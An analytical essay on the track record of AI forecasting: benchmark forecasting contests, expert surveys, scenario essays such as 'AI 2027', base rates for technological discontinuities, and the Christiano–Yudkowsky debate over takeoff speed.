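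Both stories have a basis, but the details make them less striking. Wilbur Wright's "fifty years" comes from a 1908 speech in France, where he told the story as a joke at his own expense. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), returns to the argument but gives the figure as a thousand years. That version seems to come from Orville Wright's later recollections. In either version, Wilbur made the prediction after a disappointing season of gliding. Within months the brothers had better data from a home-made wind tunnel, and by 1903 they were building an engine because they expected to fly.

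The physicist Leo Szilard recalled Fermi's figure from a conversation early in 1939. Fermi had called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when a colleague asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Within weeks, experiments at Columbia University, some of them Fermi's own, showed that splitting uranium releases the neutrons a chain reaction needs. Fermi had already considered the possibility, and as with the olympiad medal, a single case is little evidence of how good his judgment was.

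The cases show that leading inventors can be wrong by decades when success is two or three years away. But both men had changed their minds by the time success was near, so the cases do not show that insiders have no warning at that stage. Outsiders fared worse. On 9 October 1903, just after a rival's machine had crashed, the New York Times suggested in a sarcastic editorial, not a considered forecast, that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. The Wrights flew two months and eight days later.

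The later version adds that Szilard himself could not have told the American government in 1939 that the first atomic weapon would be ready to test in six years. That is true of the weapon, but the letter he drafted, which Einstein signed that August, called a chain reaction almost certain "in the immediate future", and the first one came a little over three years later. Szilard foresaw the invention and had a rough idea of when its first step would come.

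The later version also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the community estimate for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that not knowing when AI will arrive is different from knowing that it is far off, which is a more cautious claim than the one the 2017 essay makes about history.

### How much chosen cases can prove

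Yudkowsky picked his cases because they fit his claim. A fair test would cover every technology for which leading researchers gave a date, including those that came late or never came. Researchers have hoped for practical fusion power since the 1950s, for example. When *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* came out, a reader on the forum MetaFilter asked whether AI had the opposite problem, since people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

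Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would sometimes expect a long wait just before an invention arrives, as Wright did. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* compares the wait for an invention to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the one that succeeds, the expected wait is 20 rolls. If an invention has a 5% chance of arriving each year, forecasters who know this will always expect to wait 20 years, but it will arrive within five years 23% of the time. At 2% a year, the expected wait is 50 years and the invention arrives within two years about 4% of the time, so anyone who searches enough of history will find such cases.

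Yudkowsky's practical advice needs less evidence than his historical claim. A few cases are enough to show that people at the centre of a field can feel that success is decades away and be wrong, so that feeling is no reason to put off preparing. Technologies that came late do not weaken this advice, because they show only that dates are uncertain in the other direction too. The die model even supports it, since under that model the best possible forecaster would get no warning. But his historical claim is that such misjudgments happen "very often", and a few chosen cases cannot show how often they happen. That would take a record of forecasts that were not selected by how they turned out. AI has at least a partial record of this kind, because researchers have been publishing dated predictions since the 1950s.

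## How past forecasts of AI fared

The earliest dated predictions were mostly too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after their deadline. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made.

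Those predictions are hard to grade because few came with a probability or a clear way to tell whether they had come true. Since 2021, several groups have run forecasting exercises that supply both. Forecasters in these exercises have mostly expected AI's benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did, while forecasts of what AI would do outside benchmarks have more often been too early.

### Forecasts of test scores

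In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had the forecasting firm Hypermind run a contest with cash prizes. Forecasters predicted the best score AI would reach on four benchmarks by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH has problems from secondary-school mathematics contests, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

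In 2021, the best model scored 6.9% on the MATH benchmark. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt, who had helped create MATH, thought the forecasters surprisingly optimistic. But Google's Minerva scored 50.3% at the end of June 2022, within two points of the forecast for 2025. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57.1% by June 2022, and the best model scored 67.5%.

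The odds of solving a problem, p/(1−p), measure the size of such a miss better than percentage points do, because scores near the bottom of an S-shaped curve rise slowly even when progress is steady. The forecasters expected these odds to double once in the first year, but the odds doubled nearly four times.

The forecasters overestimated progress on one of the other two benchmarks, which measured how well models recognise images that someone has subtly altered to fool them. They expected about 70% accuracy by June 2022, and the best model reached about 66%.

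The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, had a broader group of participants. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for probabilities on many questions and had them try to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, mainly on politics and economics. The institute graded the forecasts that had come due and published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

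One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. It happened by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The institute also checked forecasts of progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

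The same improvements in language models drove all four results, so they amount to little more than one test. The olympiad question alone raises the credibility of the experts' forecasts, relative to the superforecasters', by a factor of about four. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give a factor of about 65. The institute found that accuracy on near-term questions had little to do with how much risk of human extinction a person had forecast, so these results do not settle who was right about that risk.

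### The expert panel and Todd's scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel that surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd graded some of the panel's forecasts, along with his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and also wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030.

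| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 | He expected 97% in 2030, so over three years |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 | More than double, and a year early |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours in April 2026 | About eight months for the public |
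| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | At least five months |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% | Too low by about 30% |

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of problems from programming contests. The time-horizon medians also appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The rest of the table follows Todd's account.

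In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, so the 94% score probably comes from a test with fewer errors than the one Todd had in mind when he forecast 32%. A flawed answer key lowers a good model's score, so some of the rise to 94% may come from the correction. The correction can't explain all of it, because models had already reached 40% on the old test by the end of 2025, a year before Todd expected 32%.

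The time-horizon question opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest measured horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart. According to Todd, models had reached three hours in April. So some of the forecasters' error was about what existing models could do, not about future progress.

Todd did better on that question, with a forecast of six hours that he considers on track. He gives two reasons for his other low forecasts. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also assumed that benchmark scores rise by a fixed number of points, but when a test is new they rise by something closer to a fixed proportion. Draper's method addresses both kinds of mistake, which concern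 parameters and structure.

He forecast that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach an annual rate of $225 billion by the end of 2026. That may turn out too high, though the likely result is still inside his interval.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Anthropic later gave a lower figure, over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Both figures come from Anthropic itself,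 and Amodei did not make clear whose code he meant.

### Mathematics in 2026

The largest recent forecasting error concerns research mathematics. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the latest survey, in December 2024, was sent to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. After removing people invited by mistake, the survey team analysed 1,580 responses. They think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

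One question was when AI would solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one of them. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether a smooth flow can break down under the equations that describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. An unreleased model produced the proof, running as up to 10,000 agents for about 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) put the cost of the computation at roughly $6 million to $10 million.

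OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but people still have to confirm that the definitions in the code match the problem the Clay Institute set.

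Mathematicians have had more trouble with the 166-page written proof. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. The Clay Institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years' wait after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians (Infobae, *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes*, 2026), so it cannot confirm the solution before the autumn of 2028. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

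The proof also seems to leave open whether a fluid can break down with no force acting on it. The Clay Institute states the problem in four versions, and OpenAI said it had established the two that amount to a disproof, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). In the proof, a smooth outside force drives a fluid that starts at rest, which meets the terms of the prize.

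How much the AI relied on people is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using AI tools from both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI started its own attempt after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before that work was released, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

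Even if the Navier–Stokes proof failed, the survey's median would look much too late. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in July an Anthropic mathematician announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the 500 leading open problems, by thezvi's count in the newsletter *AI #189*, though OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) notes that in November Alpöge made an announcement about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems. That announcement is too recent to be strong evidence.

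The 28-year miss makes the survey's median look further off than the underlying odds do. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance by 2054, and thinks it equally likely to arrive in any year until then, gives it about a 4% chance of arriving by September 2026. Most respondents probably thought the yearly chance would rise over time, which would make the figure lower. The result is still strong evidence against the survey's median, but about as strong as the evidence from the olympiad medal against the superforecasters.

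The wording of the question mattered as well. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP asked different people, some months later, and helping is easier than solving, so its forecast is not directly comparable with 2054, although it sounds far more optimistic. The experts also disagreed widely, with 81% for the top quarter of them and 30% for the bottom quarter (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

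Todd's own estimate was 7% by December 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted such progress. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". OpenAI's researchers were surprised too. Noam Brown said that when they set the model to work on all six remaining prize problems, they did not expect it to solve any.

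The main question in the same survey series is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in 2016, about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) states that the first three rounds used nearly identical questions, so new wording does not explain the shift between them. Well-calibrated forecasters change their minds often, but they should not be able to predict the direction of their next change, because if they could, they would already have changed their forecasts. The two large shifts toward earlier dates suggest that researchers keep making the same error, but four rounds with different respondents are too few to prove it.

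### Forecasts that were too early

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 the United States still had a shortage of radiologists, and training programmes there offered a record number of places. By then regulators had approved hundreds of AI products for reading scans. Most look for one or a few kinds of finding, while radiologists also decide which scans to take, talk to other doctors and carry out procedures. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

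Forecasts of driverless cars went wrong in a similar way. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, at first with a safety monitor in each car. Its rival Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, so the technology arrived fairly close to some of the optimistic dates. Waymo took nearly five more years to reach 250,000 paid rides a week, and it still served only a handful of cities. Developers had to deal with rare situations on the road, and each new city required more testing and permission.

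Predictions of mass unemployment have fared worse so far. In 2017 the investor Kai-Fu Lee said that robots were likely to replace half of all jobs within a decade. That decade ends in a few months, and nothing close to this has happened. Todd finds no large effect of AI on total output or employment yet, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected. The commentator Richard Hanania argues that the absence of growth and job losses from AI is more puzzling because people who predicted rapid progress in the technology have been right.

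AI's slow effects on the economy up to 2026 are less puzzling to forecasters who never expected fast growth. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public how AI would affect the American economy. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that only the AI experts expected growth above 4% a year, even assuming rapid AI progress to 2030. Economic output also depends on how quickly firms reorganise their work. The forecasts for 2030 cannot be checked yet, and slow effects so far do not prove that later effects will be slow too.

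A small experiment shows how wrong people can be about the usefulness of tools they already have. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists asked to forecast the result expected a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts expected 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterward, the programmers still believed that AI had sped them up by 20%.

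METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, while new recruits finished about 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many programmers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. The first result therefore applied to the tools of early 2025, and newer tools seem to have made it out of date within about a year. The first trial still shows that skilled users' impressions are poor evidence of how much AI helps them, and forecasters who rely on those impressions will make the same error.

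These misses look different from the ones on benchmarks. Hinton and Musk were right that machines could learn to do the central task, but they expected the rest of the job to follow quickly. The obstacles (regulation, rare cases and a radiologist's other duties) were all familiar in 2016, and critics mentioned them at the time.

### Two detailed scenarios

In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that described each year from 2022 to 2026. Nardo (2026) reviewed its claims in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and counts all of the following predictions as correct. Kokotajlo predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while they reason, and then agents. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5×10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and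 AI revenue in 2023 to be high enough to pay for training runs costing more than $100 million. He also expected chatbots to talk about their feelings and companies to shape what they said.

Kokotajlo got the order and rough dates of several developments right, which bears on whether forecasters can foresee new methods. His list included written reasoning, an idea that was unpublished or obscure to most forecasters in 2021.

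Kokotajlo did worse on politics and culture. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, but it was smaller than he had feared. He also expected the internet to split into separate ideological zones, such as a Christian one, and AI to shift people's political opinions. Neither happened as he described, and he has said he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four others published in April 2025, is a more detailed scenario in which AI comes to surpass people in 2027. In February 2026 its authors estimated that progress had reached about two-thirds of the pace they had forecast, and they moved their date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032, Observer reports. Todd cites a later update that puts progress at 70 to 90% of the forecast pace. Revenue, though, exceeded the forecast. The scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September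 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion.

A pace below 100% is a better result than it sounds, because the scenario's authors would have expected events to run behind it more often than not. The scenario described the course of events they thought most likely (the mode of their forecast), and their median dates were later. Forecasts of AGI usually have a long tail of late dates, which pulls the median past the mode.

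By November 2026, Kokotajlo was saying that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would probably begin in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He and his colleagues had not expected progress to accelerate as it did late that year. Within nine months Kokotajlo, the scenario's main author, went from thinking its leading date was several years too early to thinking it was about right. Nobody can fully grade the scenario until 2027 is over.

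Nardo concludes from the two scenarios that forecasts of technical progress held up, while forecasts of politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo argues that this is because technical progress follows measurable trends and political change does not. If politics increasingly decides what happens to AI, forecasts will get worse even if the technical trends continue.

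The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a few people. The technical forecasts that held up were Kokotajlo's, and most forecasters got the same kind of question wrong. Superforecasters are known for forecasting geopolitics, and they did worst on AI benchmarks. It may be fairer to say that people are better at forecasting subjects they have followed closely. Nardo also sorted the claims after knowing how they had turned out, and some could go in either group. For instance, whether AI can change people's political opinions depends on both the models' abilities and culture.

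### Missing possibilities and poor odds

Organisers can grade only the questions they asked, so every miss in the scored exercises concerned a possibility that somebody had listed. Most forecasters gave low odds to known unknowns such as AI winning olympiad gold, scoring 50% on MATH or solving a Millennium problem. They also gave low odds to radiologists keeping their jobs and to cars still needing drivers.

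Few of Steinhardt's forecasters can have foreseen how Minerva would reach its score. Its developers trained it on extra mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common of many answers. Written reasoning became popular only after the contest. The forecasters still expected a score above 50% by 2025, so they must have allowed for improvements they could not name, but they underestimated how soon those would arrive. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast also underestimated the speed of progress, although it correctly assumed that growing computation would drive it. Its central date for AGI, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues.

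The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasters appear. Organisers tend to pick hard benchmarks that models have begun to solve, and developers try to do well on the well-known ones, so scores on these tests may rise faster than general ability. Forecasts about jobs and self-driving cars are selected differently, because people remember bold public predictions that failed and nobody has counted the cautious ones that came true. This difference in selection may partly explain why forecasters seem to have underestimated how fast scores would rise and overestimated how soon AI would have practical effects.

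Timing also distorts the record, because some early arrivals are to be expected, as with the 20-sided die. If calibrated forecasters give each of 100 milestones a median arrival time of ten years, with the same chance every year until it arrives, about 13 will arrive within two years. Those 13 forecasts will then look like underestimates of progress, and the forecasters will get no credit for the other 87, because it will be too soon to call any of those milestones late. The 2054 forecast for mathematics is open to this objection, since only an early solution could have counted against it so far. Todd's scoring has a milder form of the problem. He graded forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, when some could already have been beaten but models that were behind still had time to catch up.

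Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament mostly avoid this bias, because the organisers set the dates in advance and scored the results regardless of the outcome. They are the best evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on language-model benchmarks, although both cover only a few closely related questions.

To find possibilities that forecasters failed to list, one has to start from important events and check whether anyone had asked about them. None of the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest concerned chatbots, yet fifteen months later ChatGPT became the best-known event in the field. Kokotajlo had described such chatbots in the same month as the contest, so ChatGPT was not an unknown unknown for everyone. Emergent misalignment is a better candidate for an unknown unknown, since no survey or tournament asked about it before 2025. Such a search would depend on someone's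 judgment of which events were important, and could find only those that people have noticed by now.

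## Sudden jumps and steady trends

Forecasters who underestimated scores on tests such as MATH may have misjudged the rate of steady progress, which is a mistake they can learn from. It is also possible that progress jumped, in which case no extension of the earlier trend would have predicted it. Telling the two apart requires a way to measure jumps and some idea of how often they happen.

### Measuring a jump

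AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers last revised substantially in 2020, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far beyond what extrapolation would have predicted. They measure its size in years of progress at the previous rate. For a linear trend, the calculation is

size in years = (new value − last value) / previous rate − years since the last value

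For an exponential trend, the same calculation works on the logarithms of the values. The researchers call a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and one of at least 100 years "large".

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, are a good example of a sudden jump. The record temperature rose slowly from about 4 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 35 in 1986. The next year, a ceramic called YBCO reached 93. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the previous rate as 0.41 kelvins a year. At that rate, the gain of 58 kelvins would have taken about 141 years, so YBCO was about 140 years ahead of the earlier trend.

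A forecaster in 1985 would also have had a theoretical reason to rule this out, since the accepted theory of superconductivity seemed to set a limit of about 30 kelvins. But the size of the jump depends on the rate one compares it with. After YBCO, the record rose by an average of 5.7 kelvins a year. At that rate, the same 58 kelvins would be a jump of only about nine years, too small to count as even moderate.

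The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve of that shape. This is another example of Draper's model uncertainty, since the choice of curve determines whether the ship counts as a historic anomaly or a mild surprise.

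Noisy data can also produce apparent jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* therefore calls a jump "robust" if the researchers judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Ten events produced a large, robust jump in at least one trend:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of structures
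- the *Great Eastern*, in ship size
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, in the speed of messages
- the Paris Gun of 1918, in the altitude a man-made object reached
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge, in bridge span
- nuclear weapons, in explosive power per weight
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- YBCO, in superconducting temperature

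Another five events produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years, and 48 more produced jumps that were smaller or less clear. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. These jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend, so most progress came in smaller steps even in this collection.

The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. They gathered about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs, then chose cases that looked promising and had usable data. They therefore treat the rates of jumps they found as a loose upper bound for technology in general, although they may have missed jumps in some trends that covered only short periods.

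Several famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin, for example, did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of the earlier trend. Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a jump of that size. Ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition, although that trend was based on only two years of earlier data.

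Some of the ten jumps were foreseeable. Aeroplanes became faster and flew farther each year, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could cover the whole distance. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. A ballistic missile gets no thrust for most of its flight, so it cannot cross the ocean unless it travels at about 7,000 knots. Someone who had charted the range of aircraft or the speed of rockets could have predicted a jump in the Atlantic record, and roughly its size. A jump in one measure can therefore come from steady progress in another that forecasters weren't watching.

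### A base rate from 50 technologies

To estimate how often ordinary technologies make sudden jumps, one needs a sample that wasn't selected for them. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology and read about each, mostly on Wikipedia. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the sample.

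Sempere guessed that about a third of the big jumps would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standards. That would be 4 technologies in 50, which he rounded to a 10% chance that a given technology ever makes such a jump. He estimated that a technology that makes one has about a 1% chance of making it in any given year. Multiplying the two gives a technology a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, or about 1% over a decade.

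The guess of one third has some support. AI Impacts had already studied seven of the technologies that Sempere rated as plausible big jumps, and found large, robust jumps in three. But it picked those cases because they looked promising, so the true proportion is probably lower.

For AI, Sempere raised his estimates to a 30% chance that the field ever makes a large, robust jump and, if it does, a 2% chance of one each year. Together, these give about a 5% chance of a jump over ten years. He admitted that he had no principled method for this adjustment, so it's better to treat the 5% as one experienced forecaster's opinion than as a measured rate.

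These rates apply to a single technology or trend, but people who follow AI watch dozens of benchmarks. If 30 independent trends each have a 0.1% chance of a jump per year, the chance of at least one jump in a decade is about 26%. Benchmarks are not independent, so this figure is too high for AI. But someone who reports only the most dramatic chart will still find a jump in far more than 0.1% of years.

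### Choosing what to measure

One of the largest jumps that AI Impacts found was in explosives. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT by weight, and that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. AI Impacts calculates in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* that this equals about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

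Early atomic bombs may not have delivered any more explosive power per dollar than TNT. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Building one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, and the average cost, including development, was about $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure covers only the explosive, while the nuclear figures cover the whole bomb. AI Impacts did not have a long enough series of prices to calculate a discontinuity in cost.

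AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason for the difference. People search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. Armies care about the cost of destruction, and somewhat less about the weight of the explosive. The wider collection fits this explanation:

| What the trend measured | Trends | With a jump of at least 10 years | With a jump of at least 100 years |
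|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other measures | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Six trends is a small sample, and these counts include jumps that were not robust. Still, the difference between 11 of 16 and 0 of 6 is large enough to take seriously.

Critics reply that this makes continuity too easy to find. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to graph, even if it did not look gradual at the time on the measures they cared about. The Japanese government in 1945 would have learned little from a chart of explosive power per dollar. A smooth trend helps a forecaster only if someone can identify it beforehand and it predicts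 the effects that matter.

### Christiano's argument and the nuclear reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied the idea of continuity to advanced AI in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse, because worse versions of a technology are easier to make. The slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on the economy and military power. He therefore expected AI to transform the world before the most powerful systems exist.

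Christiano's test for a "slow takeoff" is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects that it will. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than world output has ever grown.

Human evolution is the obvious counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but almost no technology, while humans have gone to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful or for doing science, and that traits can change abruptly when nothing is optimising them. But AI developers try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve more smoothly. The explanation for explosives is much the same, and Christiano called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the historical pattern.

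Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that slightly worse systems always come first, but denied that they must have nearly the same effects. He thought a small addition can carry a technology over a threshold. About an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago in 1942, its pile of uranium and graphite could almost do so, yet it produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' earlier machines were not simply slower versions of their first aeroplane. In his view, the addition that separated humans from chimpanzees shows that intelligence has such thresholds too.

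People often confuse two nuclear examples of sudden change. One is the chain reaction, in which a single pile goes quickly from nearly inert to highly reactive. The other is the jump in explosive power between 1940 and 1945, which AI Impacts thinks happened mainly because atomic nuclei hold far more energy than chemical bonds. Grace points out that Yudkowsky's comparison with AI concerns only the chain reaction. An AI jump like the one in explosive power would need a similarly large reserve of ability that present methods cannot reach.

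Money also played a part. Physicists mostly came to believe nuclear weapons were possible from about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1% of a year's output on them. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* asks whether the spending caused the jump or the size of the possible jump attracted the spending. A similar surge in spending would be harder in AI because AI chips already take up about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, and no government could multiply the supply a hundredfold within a few years.

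Christiano and Yudkowsky each seem right about different measures. Christiano's argument is strong for broad measures that companies spend billions trying to improve, such as revenue or average test scores. Yudkowsky's examples show that smooth progress in a technology does not guarantee smooth effects, but they do not show how often thresholds matter. The growth of AI revenue since 2022 somewhat favours Christiano, because weaker systems have been useful well before AGI. His test is still unresolved, since growth in world output has not sped up noticeably. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until AI ends the world, so he would not find steady growth reassuring.

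### When inventions average out

Trends can also stay smooth because inventions are numerous. Suppose that many separate inventions each add something to progress, measured in doublings so that the contributions add up. Nobody can foresee any particular invention, but the large ones and the disappointments partly cancel. If the contributions are independent, the relative spread of the total is

relative spread = c · √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

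where c is the uncertainty of one contribution as a fraction of its expected size, and each w is the share of total progress expected from one invention. When all n shares are equal, this becomes c/√n. If c is 1, so that each contribution is as uncertain as it is large, a hundred equal inventions give a total that is uncertain by only 10%. Four give 50%.

When a few inventions supply most of the progress, the number of small ones hardly affects the relative spread. If one invention supplies 70% of the progress and a thousand others share the rest, the relative spread is still about 70%. The forecast then depends mostly on whether and when that one invention arrives. 80,000 Hours counts one new source of progress every one or two years. At that rate, there would be two to four in four years, with a relative spread of 50 to 70% in what they contribute.

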